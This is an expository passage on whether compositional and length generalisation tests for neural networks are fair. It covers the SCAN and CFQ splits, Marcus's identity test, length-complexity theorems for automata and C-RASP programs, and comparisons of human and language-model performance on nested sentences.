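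Keysers and colleagues then wrote a procedure that assigns examples to training or test one at a time, to maximise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. They applied it to CFQ, their set of 239,357 questions that a system must translate into database queries, and to SCAN, a set of simple movement commands. Three network designs scored between 97% and 100% on random splits, but on the new splits they scored between 14.9% and 18.9% on CFQ and between 1.1% and 6.1% on SCAN. Across many CFQ splits, compound divergence explained between 81% and 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained at most 22%.

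A high compound divergence makes a split hard but not necessarily fair. Suppose the training set is f(0, 0) and f(3, 2), and the test set is f(3, 0) and f(0, 2). Each value of x and y is equally common in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0, and no combination occurs in both, so the compound divergence is 1. The split is ideal by these measures, but the training set doesn't determine the test answers, even given that f is a sum. CFQ has far more training examples, which probably include much of what a learner needs, but the divergences alone can't establish this.

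A single number for the whole split also hides differences between test questions. In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) predicted which questions models would get wrong. They used tasks where a system translates a sentence into a program, and represented each program as a tree of symbols. A local structure is a group of two to four neighbouring symbols in this tree. In their account, a question is hard if its program contains a local structure that never occurs in training, unless training contains a very similar one.

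Two structures count as similar if they differ in only one symbol and the two symbols appear in similar surroundings. For instance, suppose the symbols "exists" and "most" occur below the same symbols in training programs, and share one of the two symbols that occur below them. Their similarity is then the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%. The whole program is as easy as its least familiar structure:

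easiness(p) = min over structures s in p of [max over training structures t of similarity(s, t)].

For each of five kinds of data, the best version of the rule ranked a solved question as easier than an unsolved one with a probability between 78% and 93%. A rule based on length did no better than chance. Four pretrained models were either all correct or all wrong on 75% to 87% of questions, compared with the 16% to 57% expected if their errors were unrelated. Bogin and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends mostly on the question and the training set, not on the model.

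Models may agree, though, either because the training data leaves the answer open or because they share an inductive bias that leads them all to miss it. The exception for similar structures relies on analogy. If "most" has appeared in some place and "exists" has otherwise behaved like "most", then "exists" can probably appear there too. This inference has no basis when a symbol has appeared in too few contexts to compare.

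### Marcus's identity test

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), the psychologist Gary Marcus built a test around such symbols. A learner has seen 2 paired with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8, and now has to respond to 7. People would answer 7, but the examples also fit the rule "copy even numbers and subtract 1 from odd ones", which gives 6. Marcus acknowledged that any answer is possible in principle, but argued that the popular neural networks of the time could not be good models of the human mind because they didn't generalise as people do.

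*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) describes how people trained only on even numbers usually copy odd ones without difficulty, whereas standard networks fail. The networks received the numbers in binary, where every even number ends in 0. Their training examples therefore also fit a rival rule, "copy every digit except the last, and always write 0 there", which turns 0111 (seven) into 0110 (six). This rule looks much less contrived in binary. The last digit was always 0 in training, so a learner that treats each digit separately has no reason to prefer copying it.

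A standard network treats the digits separately. Training changes each connection in proportion to the input it carries. If that input is always 0, the connection still has its random starting strength when the first odd number arrives. The test is fair if the learner may assume that the same operation applies to every digit. Without this assumption, the training examples don't determine the answer to 7.

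Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose a learner is told that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people will immediately judge YY good and YZ bad. Let τ be the operation that swaps Y and Z in the second position of a word, and let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner trained on data D gives to the word w. The theorem has two assumptions:

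1. The learner has no built-in preference between Y and Z, so swapping them in both the data and the question leaves the rating unchanged: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).
2. The training data contain neither letter, so τ(D) = D.

Therefore, L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). With w = YY, the learner must give YY and YZ the same rating.

Whether a network meets the first assumption depends on how the letters are encoded. In one-hot encoding, each letter has its own input unit, which is 1 for that letter and 0 for all others. A two-letter word needs two separate banks of 26 units. A person reading YY sees the same shape twice, but nothing in the network's input indicates that the Y units in the two banks stand for the same letter. The network can learn which units match for the letters in the training words, but not for Y and Z, so it has no basis for treating YY and ZZ, rather than YZ and ZY,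 as the matching pairs.

The researchers confirmed this in experiments with the words AA to XX and a sample of mismatched words. Networks with one-hot encoding rated YY no higher than YZ. Networks partly succeeded when each letter was encoded as a pattern of three active units out of 26, because letters then share units and the network can learn from other letters how the two banks correspond. So the test isn't really the same for people and one-hot networks, since people have information that the networks lack.

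Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, went further and gave each object a list of random numbers as its code. A simple network can then recognise two identical objects by adding up the differences |aᵢ − bᵢ| between their codes, since the sum is zero only if the codes are the same. Networks learned to do something equivalent from examples, and after somewhat more than 1,000 training pairs they were nearly perfect on objects absent from training.

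Geiger and colleagues agree with Marcus that networks with one-hot inputs can't learn identity in general, but reject his conclusion that networks need built-in operations on symbols. Their results support both points. The objects in their test were new, but the codes for them came from the same random source as the training codes, so the test was in-distribution at the level of the numbers in the codes. Whether a test involves a new symbol therefore depends on the representation, as does the line between interpolation and extrapolation.

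### ABA sequences and the connectionist replies

In a related experiment published in 1999, Marcus and three co-authors played seven-month-old infants syllable sequences in the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", or ABB. The infants then heard sequences of new syllables, and their attention differed depending on whether these followed the familiar pattern. Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, report that the experimenters couldn't reproduce this behaviour with neural networks and attributed the failure to a whole class of networks that don't manipulate symbols.

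Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, soon objected. Altmann and Dienes called the conclusion "premature" because their own networks had distinguished the test sequences as the infants had. Shultz and Bale (2001), in *Neural Network Simulation of Infant Familiarization to Artificial Sentences*, also reproduced the infants' behaviour without explicit rules, and argued that the data don't favour rules over networks. Before the test, Jeffrey Elman trained his network to detect whether a syllable repeated the previous one. This changed the test, because his network had prior training that the original ones lacked. But infants have also heard a great deal of speech by seven months, so it isn't obvious which comparison is fair.

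The replies did not end the dispute. According to Geiger and colleagues, the two sides had no agreed standard for how general a learned rule had to be. Their own test used a strict standard, with no overlap between training and test objects and no examples of wrong sequences. An ordinary language model can't attempt such a test, because it chooses its next word from a fixed list and never learns to choose words that were absent from training. They therefore had the network predict a numerical code, and counted the object with the nearest code as its answer. After training on all 380 ABA sequences that 20 objects allow, the network continued the pattern with new objects. It needed tens of thousands of presentations, far more than the infants did.

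They also tested whether a network could compare comparisons. Given two pairs of objects, the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The researchers took a network that had learned only to compare single objects and arranged for it to reuse this skill at both levels. It scored above chance without any training on the new task and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. Because the researchers set up the reuse by hand, the result shows that the learned comparison is reusable, but not that a network would discover how to reuse it.

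### "Jump" in SCAN

The best-known test with a rarely seen word is part of SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. SCAN has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and a system has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, where LTURN is a left turn. In the "jump" split, the training set contains "jump" only as a complete command, but it contains "walk", "run" and "look" both alone and in every combination. The test set consists of all the longer commands with "jump".

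Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of the then-standard recurrent networks, and repeated the experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command. The table gives the best average result for each test. For the last three rows, they retrained the network that had done best on "jump", adding a few of the longer commands to its training data.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
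| "Turn left" seen only alone | 90.3% |
| "Jump" seen only alone | 1.2% |
| "Jump" also seen in 8 longer commands | 38.3% |
| "Jump" also seen in 16 longer commands | 77.8% |
| "Jump" also seen in 32 longer commands | 88.4% |

The difference between "turn left" and "jump" comes from their outputs. The action LTURN occurs in the translations of many other training commands, such as "walk left", so the networks were trained to produce it in sequences. JUMP occurs only in the translation of "jump". The networks' internal representations reflect this isolation. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, the similarity of "run" to "look" was 0.73, but the command closest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

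Is the "jump" split fair? Like the three corners of the sum, it provides three combinations in training ("walk", "walk twice" and "jump") and tests the fourth ("jump twice"). If verbs and modifiers act independently, the answer must be JUMP JUMP, but the training data also fit the rule that "twice" repeats every action except JUMP. A reference learner that keeps lookup tables would fail because it has no row for "twice" with JUMP.

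Lake and Baroni argue that the training set contains enough evidence because it shows "twice" applied to many different commands, which supports the general rule that "x twice" means doing x two times. A learner that has extracted this rule only has to put JUMP in place of x. They also concede that the split may be too opaque for a computational model, which "could lack evidence" that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Their argument establishes what "twice" does to anything that can take the place of x, but not that "jump" can take that place. The only evidence that it can is that "jump", like the three other verbs, can stand alone and produces a single action.

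The added commands are meant to meet this objection. Even one would show that "jump" combines with other words, and a learner that had already grouped "jump" with "walk" would need no more than that. The network still got most new commands wrong after eight added commands, which is better evidence against it than the original 1.2%. It improved later, but each added command also shows directly how to use JUMP in a sequence, so the improvement doesn't prove that the network ever connected "jump" with "walk".

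According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the same group criticised its own earlier findings in a follow-up and proposed splits in which every word is familiar. One of these splits withholds the phrase "around right". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) lists some of its training commands: "run left" and "run right", "jump opposite left" and "jump opposite right", and "look around left". The training data therefore contain repeated evidence that "right" behaves like "left". Recurrent networks failed this test as well, and a lack of evidence about the word "right" is a much weaker explanation for this failure.

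### More verbs, same "jump"

In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added invented verbs to the training set without changing the evidence about "jump", which still appeared only once, by itself. The new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", combined with other words exactly as "walk" does. Other examples were removed so that the training set didn't grow. As the number of verbs increased, both transformers and recurrent networks became more accurate on the original test, and transformers became nearly perfect. With enough verbs, about 2,000 training examples were sufficient, less than a fifth of the original number.

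A calculation suggests why having more verbs could help. Suppose a learner has met n verbs that can stand alone, and all of them also combine with modifiers in the regular way. If it initially considered every proportion of regular verbs equally likely, the probability that the next verb is regular is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 80% with the three verbs in SCAN and 99% with 100 verbs. Networks don't perform this calculation explicitly, but Patel and colleagues found that the representation of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as their number grew.

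The added verbs had to appear often enough in longer commands. In one training set, 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, another 30% in ten, and the rest in only one. Networks trained on this set struggled with the test, even though every verb appeared in combination with other words. As with the apples and shields, information can be present in the training data but too rare to influence what a network learns.

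Another experiment explains the old result for "turn left". The researchers kept the original training set but made "jump" a second word for WALK. "Jump" still appeared only once, but a transformer now got nearly all the test commands right because it had already seen WALK in many sequences. A similar overlap explains the apparent success of the transformers that Pruthi and colleagues trained on string operations.

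Patel and colleagues conclude that earlier work underestimated standard networks. Their results refute the claim that such networks can't apply what they have learned to a word seen only in isolation. But they got the improvement by adding verbs to the training data, so it doesn't show that the networks would have passed the original test with better training on the original data.

One of their experiments comes close to settling whether the original split can be solved. They first trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then continued with the original SCAN training set. The network did very poorly on "jump" when all its connections could change in the second stage, but was nearly perfect when only its representations of words and actions could change. The frozen part of the network embodied the assumption that all verbs combine in the same way, and with that assumption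 the original data were enough. This network works much like a reference learner, except that its assumption came from additional data rather than from a designer's explicit definition.

Other methods build in a related assumption directly. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) adds a component that translates individual words into actions. Most versions reached 99% on the "jump" split in at least one training run. Li has used the 2025 theorem on composition trees to explain why a specialised algorithm from 2019 succeeds on the same split.

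The split is therefore fair if its designer states that "jump" belongs to the same class as the other verbs. Without that statement, the data make the intended answer plausible but don't determine it, and a system may score low because it reasonably did not generalise from three verbs. People usually assume a new verb behaves like the ones they know, but they base that assumption on a lifetime of experience with other verbs.

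A high score on "jump" also covers only one kind of new combination. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) reports that most models with near-perfect results on it scored below 10% on the SCAN splits with maximum compound divergence. Those splits don't isolate a single word. For example, a model may have seen "jump left twice" and "jump around left thrice" in training, and then have to apply "twice" to the whole phrase "jump around left".

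## Inputs longer or deeper than any in training

The designer of a length generalisation test assumes that the rule for short inputs also holds for long ones. The parts and their combinations may all be familiar, so this differs from the assumption needed to test "jump twice", which is about how the parts combine. Short examples alone never establish that the rule continues to hold, as Kripke showed with "quus". But a rule that changes above a certain length is usually more complicated than one that doesn't, so a limit on the true rule's complexity can determine how long the training inputs have to be.

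The smallest example uses inputs made of a single repeated symbol, so only their length matters. A finite automaton is a machine that reads an input one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts the input if it ends in an accepting state. The rules "odd length" and "at least one symbol" each need an automaton with two states.

| Length of the input | "Odd length" | "At least one symbol" |
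|---|---|---|
| 0 | reject | reject |
| 1 | accept | accept |
| 2 | reject | accept |
| 3 | accept | accept |

Both automata start in a rejecting state and move to an accepting state after one symbol. They differ only in that the next symbol returns the first automaton to its starting state and leaves the other in the accepting state. Inputs of length 0 and 1 have no second symbol, so if training includes only these lengths, the data fit both automata equally well and a test on longer inputs is unfair.

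Adding length 2 makes the test fair for a learner that assumes at most two states. There are eight ways to label the lengths 0, 1 and 2. Two-state automata can produce six of them, and under the learner's assumption each of the six determines the labels of all longer inputs. A learner that allows three states needs longer training inputs, because "exactly one symbol" and "odd length" agree up to length 2 and first differ at length 3.

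### Length complexity

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, extend this reasoning to whole classes of rules. They start from E. Mark Gold's 1967 result on identification in the limit. Suppose a learner has a list of all candidate rules and always picks the first one that fits the data so far. Every wrong rule ahead of the true one disagrees with it on some input, and that input turns up at some point. Only finitely many rules are ahead of the true one, so the learner eventually reaches it and keeps it. This works for any class of rules that a computer can list, but the learner may need extremely long inputs, and Gold's result doesn't indicate how long.

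Chen and colleagues order the list by complexity, so that the learner always picks the simplest rule that fits. If F_c is the set of all rules with a complexity of at most c, its length complexity is

N(F_c) = the smallest n such that any two different rules in F_c disagree on some input of length n or less.

They prove that, in the worst case, no learner can find the true rule from inputs shorter than N(F_c), and that the simplest-rule learner needs none longer. If training stops before N(F_c), some pair of rules in the set fits the same data, and whichever one the learner picks is wrong if the other is true. If training includes every input up to N(F_c), the data contradict every wrong rule that is at least as simple as the true one. The simplest-rule learner can therefore serve as a reference learner for length tests. It doesn't need to know c, but the test designer does, to tell whether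 the training inputs are long enough.

For automata with at most c states, inputs up to length 2c − 2 are enough to distinguish any two that accept different inputs. The limit is length 2 for two states, as in the example, and length 4 for three states. Some pairs need the full length. The rules "the length leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3" and "the length is even and not zero" each need three states. Both accept length 2 and reject lengths 0, 1 and 3, so they first differ at length 4.

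### Nesting, and a bound that nobody can compute

A finite automaton can't check brackets if there is no limit on how deeply they can be nested, because it would have to store an unlimited number of open brackets. Context-free grammars, which linguists and programmers use to describe nested structures, can handle nesting of any depth.

With nested inputs, depth matters as well as length. Consider the rules "the brackets balance" and "the brackets balance and are never more than four deep". They agree on every string of up to nine brackets and first differ on five opening brackets followed by five closing ones. But they also agree on a string of a thousand brackets if it is never more than four deep, so even very long training inputs can leave the rule open. (The repaired ReaSCAN test relied on an assumption to fill this gap.)

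For every size c there are finitely many grammars, so their length complexity is a definite number. Chen and colleagues prove, however, that no program can calculate it, or even an upper limit on it, from c:

1. Suppose a program could calculate such a limit.
2. Take any two grammars, let c be the size of the larger one, and calculate the limit for c.
3. Check whether the grammars agree on every string up to that length. There are finitely many such strings, so this check always finishes.
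4. If the grammars disagree on a string, they describe different languages. If they agree on all of them, they describe the same language, by the definition of length complexity.
5. This procedure would decide whether any two context-free grammars are equivalent, which is known to be impossible. The program in step 1 therefore can't exist.

If a test designer assumes only that the true rule is a grammar of a certain size, there is no general formula for how long the training inputs must be. The designer can still compare particular rival rules, as with the two bracket rules, or make a narrower assumption.

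### Bounds for rules that transformers can express

C-RASP is a small programming language that researchers use as a model of what transformers can compute. Its programs count how many symbols so far have some property, then add, subtract and compare the counts. The simplest programs that Chen and colleagues study accept a string of n binary digits if

a · (number of ones) − b · n − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T in absolute value, and a is positive. For these programs, training inputs up to a length on the order of T² are sufficient. Larger constants allow finer distinctions, and it takes longer strings to reveal them. For example, "more than half of the digits are ones" and "more than 51% are ones" agree on every string shorter than 51 digits. A string of 51 digits with 26 ones separates them, because 26/51 is just under 51%.

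Chen and colleagues also study a class of two-layer programs, in which the first layer makes K such comparisons at every position and the second counts how often each one holds. For these programs, the sufficient length is at most about T raised to a power proportional to K.

This result does not extend to all two-layer programs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no computable length bound exists for C-RASP programs with two or more layers. The two results are consistent because the class Chen and colleagues studied excludes constant offsets, such as the 4 in "at most 4 more opening brackets than closing ones", and can't express even limited nesting.

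The proof turns any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation. If the smallest solution is enormous, this program rejects all shorter strings, just as a program that rejects everything would. No general method can determine whether such an equation has a solution, so none can determine how long the training strings must be to tell the two programs apart.

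A computable bound does exist for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, including inside attention, which combines information from different positions. But Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that this bound grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognise strings with at least 2ᵖ copies of the letter a. If p = 16, it behaves the same as a transformer that rejects every string on all inputs with fewer than 65,536 copies.

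### What a failure shows when training is only a sample

Chen and colleagues assume that the learner sees the correct answer for every string up to the required length and has unlimited compute. Real training is very different, because there are about 2.3 quadrillion binary strings of up to 50 digits, and even finding the smallest automaton that fits a dataset is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

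The interpretation of a real system's failure therefore depends on its training data. If the data stop short of the length complexity, the system may have learned a rule that fits them just as well as the intended one, unless the designer can justify a stronger assumption. If the data include every string up to that length, they determine the answers, and the failure shows that the system is biased towards a different kind of rule or didn't find the simplest one. A sample falls between these cases, because it can contain very long strings and still miss the ones on which the competing rules disagree.

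*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies how the number and length of training strings interact. One of its tasks is to detect whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. The answer is always no for strings of fewer than 15 letters, so a model that always answers no is correct on any number of them. Only about one in 335,000 random strings of 15 letters contains every letter, compared with more than nine in ten random strings of 75 letters.

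Their theorem has the same shape. It applies to transformers of fixed precision that fit N random strings of up to K symbols perfectly. With high probability, their error rate on longer strings is at most

constant / (N · p(K)),

where p(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a success probability of 1/s. Here s is the number of symbols in the alphabet, and C depends on the size of the transformers. If K is less than C, p(K) is zero, and no number of training strings provides a guarantee. With s = 2 and C = 10, p(K) is 1/1,024 at length 10 and 0.59 at length 20. Doubling the length then improves the guarantee as much as using 600 times as many strings.

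Henry and colleagues found a similar trade-off in transformers trained in the ordinary way and tested on strings five times as long as those in training. Their theorem can't predict the exact numbers for such models, because its constants become extremely large at full precision.

A 2021 experiment cited by Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also suggests that the length of training examples matters more than their number. Models with between 50 million and 3 billion parameters couldn't add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers led to some success with 60-digit ones, but adding more examples beyond a certain number made little difference.

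### The RASP-L conjecture

The theorems concern idealised learners. To predict what ordinary transformers do, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, used RASP-L, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops, and it allows only simple operations on positions, such as moving to the next one or checking which of two comes first. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

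- **Realizability.** A single transformer can perform the task at every length.
- **Simplicity.** A short RASP-L program can perform it too.
- **Diversity.** No shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but gives different answers elsewhere.

The diversity requirement is close to a fairness condition. It requires the training data to rule out every program simpler than the intended one, using a measure of simplicity designed for transformers. In one task, counting from one number to another (for example, from 2 to 5), a transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect on sequences of 100. When all training sequences had the same length, it didn't generalise at all. A program that always stops after that many steps would also have fitted those data.

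Finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a sequence without repeated symbols also have short RASP-L programs, and transformers handled longer inputs well on all three. They failed on longer inputs for addition, copying with repeated symbols, and parity (deciding whether the number of ones is even), which have no such program. On parity and addition, they did no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than those in training.

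Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their idealised learner chooses the simplest transformer, by a particular measure, that matches the true rule on all inputs up to length n/2. If the rule can be written in C-RASP extended with some simple operations on positions, the learner's answers are correct up to length n once n is large enough. Like Gold's result, the theorem doesn't specify how large n must be.

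One test of the prediction used 17 tasks that finite automata can perform, with training inputs of up to 50 symbols and test inputs of 101 to 150. Thirteen of the tasks have known C-RASP programs, and the other four have been proved to have none. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs only on the 13 tasks with programs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as highly predictive in later experiments too.

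One of the four failures was "flip-flop", in which the network has to remember the last letter other than e. Neither this task nor parity has a C-RASP program, although an automaton needs only two states for each. By the bound 2c − 2, a learner that picks the smallest automaton could learn either task from all strings up to length 2. Training inputs of 50 symbols are far longer, so short training inputs are a poor explanation for the failure. A learner restricted to C-RASP programs would fail on these tasks however long its training inputs were, because the correct rule is not among those programs. Huang and colleagues report that LSTMs do well on all 17 tasks.

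### Missing evidence or an unsuitable architecture

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the architecture can be the obstacle, in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They found a procedure that decides, for any finite automaton, whether an equivalent C-RASP program exists, and tested it on 125 languages. For each language, they trained transformers on words of up to 50 letters and tested them on words of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length for languages with a C-RASP program, but collapsed soon after it for the others.

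Two of the languages look almost the same. Words in the first are chains of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", while the second uses "ab" and "aabb". Transformers generalised on the first but not on the second, which has no C-RASP program, although the second has the smaller automaton (five states against six, counting the state for words that have already broken the rule).

The networks had to give the automaton's state after every letter, so the training data included the intermediate values that Geiger and colleagues' lookup learner needs. If the next state depends only on the current state and the next letter, the six-letter word "abaabb" contains every step needed for any valid word in the second language. Under this assumption, the test is fair by a wide margin.

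The networks had also reached 100% accuracy at the training lengths, and the researchers had picked the settings that did best on the longest words. Poor training is therefore unlikely to explain the collapse. But these transformers had no position codes, the numbers that mark each symbol's position, so the result doesn't cover every transformer design.

Position codes can also make a transformer fail on longer inputs. Many transformers learn a separate code for each position. If position 60 never occurs in training, its code keeps its random starting values, as does the connection for the last digit in Marcus's identity test. The network then hasn't learned to apply the rule at that position, even though the training data may fully determine the rule. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by placing each training example at different positions in the input.

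Changing either the data or the network can help locate the cause of a failure. The table lists four successful changes. The one for copying comes from *Repeat After Me* (2024) and the others from Zhou and colleagues.

| Task | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Training sequences of many lengths instead of one | Nearly perfect at twice the longest training length |
| Addition with long carries | More long carries in training | Generalises to longer numbers |
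| Copying | A different position code, with training lengths still up to 50 | Nearly perfect up to length 1,000 |
| Parity | The network writes down the running result, with labels for the positions | Most runs perfect at length 50 after training beyond length 35 |

In addition, the carry out of a column depends on the carry into it only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens in one of ten random columns. The chance that this happens in ten given columns in a row is one in ten billion. A training set of random sums therefore contains long numbers but practically no carries that pass through many columns, much like a training set of long but shallow brackets.

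The new position code adds no evidence about copying, so the original training lengths must have been sufficient for a network with a suitable inductive bias. It is less clear that they were sufficient for parity, because the written steps also give the network intermediate values during training. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) improved results on copying, parity and addition with a network that repeats its steps as often as the problem requires. The same reservation applies to these results, because the training also took into account how many steps each problem needs.

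No architecture is best at everything. In the copying experiment, LSTMs and Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent network, dropped to zero almost as soon as the inputs exceeded the training length, while ordinary transformers declined gradually. (Long answers can also fail because of their format, for example if they need variable names that never occurred in training or exceed an output limit.)

Generalising reliably to much greater lengths is still difficult, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026). In its Sudoku experiments, the total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude between training and test, but the network worked in segments of similar length throughout. This makes the task easier because no segment has to be much longer than those in training.

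Training on large amounts of text doesn't remove the limits either. *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (2025) tested pretrained models on copying and on looking up items in a sequence. Pretraining made some versions of these tasks easier, but the models still struggled when the relevant item occurred more than once. Further training on the tasks restored generalisation to longer inputs where the theory predicts it is possible.

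## What people and pretrained models already know before the test

Designers who can't prove that the training data determine the test answers often point to people instead. Marcus did so with his identity test. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People solve the test items.
2. These people had no more relevant experience than the model.
3. Therefore the model's experience was sufficient to solve the items.

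Even if both premises are true, the conclusion holds only for a learner that makes the same assumptions as people. People may agree on an answer because they share an inductive bias, not because the examples rule out the alternatives. The designer then has to include that bias in the stated assumptions, and a model may fail only because it lacks the bias.

The premise about experience is usually the weakest part of the argument. Adults come to a test with decades of experience of language, schooling and games, and experimenters often also give them instructions and practice. A large language model has been trained on far more text than any person has read, but it may receive no explanation of the task.

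### Practice for people, none for the model

*Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) re-examined a comparison in which people had beaten language models at grammar. The test sentences contain one clause inside another. After "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", the next verb must be "interrupts" rather than "interrupt", because the boy does the interrupting. The other two nouns are plural, which makes the singular verb harder to choose.

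In the original experiments, Lakretz and colleagues gave people 40 practice trials that covered every type of sentence, and told them after each trial in the experiment whether they had been right. The language models received only the beginning of each test sentence. On the hardest type, the models chose the wrong verb more than half the time.

Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a few correct sentences to read before each question. The two-sentence prompts contained only simpler structures, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy". The eight-sentence prompts included one or two longer sentences, but none of the hardest type. No noun or verb from the prompts occurred in the test. Each row of the table gives an example of one sentence type and the model's error rate on it.

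| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | No prompt | Two sentences | Eight sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actors that the boys behind the daughters | interrupt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The actors that the boy behind the daughter | interrupts | 40.8% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| The actor that the boy behind the daughters | interrupts | 72.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| The actors that the boy behind the daughters | interrupts | 91.8% | 19.2% | 15.8% |

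When the model was given two sentences to read first, it did better than the trained people on every type, and so did a model a tenth of its size. When Lampinen nested the sentences one level deeper, the larger model chose the wrong verb in 38.7% of the hardest cases, still a lower error rate than people had on the shallower sentences.

Two sentences are too few to teach English grammar, so the model must already have learned the rule. Even prompts with no nested sentences brought its error rate well below people's. Lampinen's explanation is that the prompt indicates what kind of text to continue. The model had learned to imitate internet text, including hurried forum comments, whereas people in a laboratory know that the experimenter wants correct grammar. So the unprompted model had the necessary knowledge but no indication that the test required correct grammar.

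Imitating careless writers would hardly make a model wrong 92% of the time, so it can't be the whole explanation. Lampinen suggests that a fixed preference for one answer can determine the output when the model is less certain of the context. The error rates are consistent with a preference for plural verbs. The unprompted model was wrong only 14.9% of the time after "The actor that the boys behind the daughter", where the plural is correct and the nearest noun is singular.

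The human results were also less clear than they had seemed. Lampinen found that when people first met the hardest types of sentence after the practice trials, they were not clearly better than chance. Their errors on the hardest type then tended to decrease with repetition. Only 55 people completed the experiment, and each met this type five times, so the trend could be a coincidence (p = 0.063). If the trend is real, people succeeded partly because of experience they gained during the test.

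Some differences remain in the new comparison. The people read Italian and had to spot violations, whereas the model read English and chose between two verbs. The model had also seen far more language than a person hears, and Lampinen leaves open whether it could have learned these structures from as little as a person gets. Neither version of the comparison satisfies the premise of equal experience, because people had more practice at the task and the model had more experience of language.

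People can also fail when the answer is fully determined. Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, used sentences such as "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy" and asked who saw whom. English grammar allows only one answer (the driver saw the student), but most people find such sentences almost impossible to understand, probably because they have to keep several unfinished clauses in memory. With five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 100% of the questions correctly for sentences like this one and 84.5% for sentences with two more levels of nesting. Without examples, it scored 50% and 19.5%.

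Part of this success may come from a shortcut, since the two nouns just before "saw" always give the answer. Hardt therefore also asked about the next verb, "hit", for which this shortcut fails. At the greatest depth, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 41% with five examples but reached 84% with 25. All the examples had the same depth as the question, so they gave the model much more help than Lampinen's prompts did. Still, a designer who discarded every item that people fail would have discarded these questions, although their answers follow from the rules of English.

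### What people assume before they see any examples

Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, gave people a task modelled on SCAN, but in an invented language. The participants had to translate nonsense words into rows of coloured circles. Four words each stood for one colour, and three others worked as functions:

- "Fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
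- "Blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

The participants saw 14 examples in all. One colour word, "zup", appeared only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN.

Lake and colleagues also had to include examples that show the correct order of operations, and they did. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green if "kiki" applies to the whole phrase on its left. If "kiki" first combined "dax" with "lug", and "blicket" then applied to the result, it would mean green, blue, red, green.

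People correctly translated 84.3% of the new instructions that used a single function and 76.0% of those that combined functions. They correctly translated 72.5% of the instructions that were longer than any example. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never scored above 2.5%.

The human figures exclude participants who missed attention checks and answers from stages where a participant hadn't mastered the examples. Without these exclusions, overall accuracy was 72.0%. The exclusions make sense if the question is whether the examples were sufficient, because someone who didn't learn the examples can't show what follows from them. The same standard should then apply to networks, whose results should count only if they have fitted their training data.

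The networks started from random weights, whereas the participants already spoke a language. Nonsense words hide the meanings of familiar words, but participants still expect a word to keep its meaning from one sentence to the next. The experiment therefore doesn't satisfy the premise of equal experience either. It does show that 14 examples are enough for most people.

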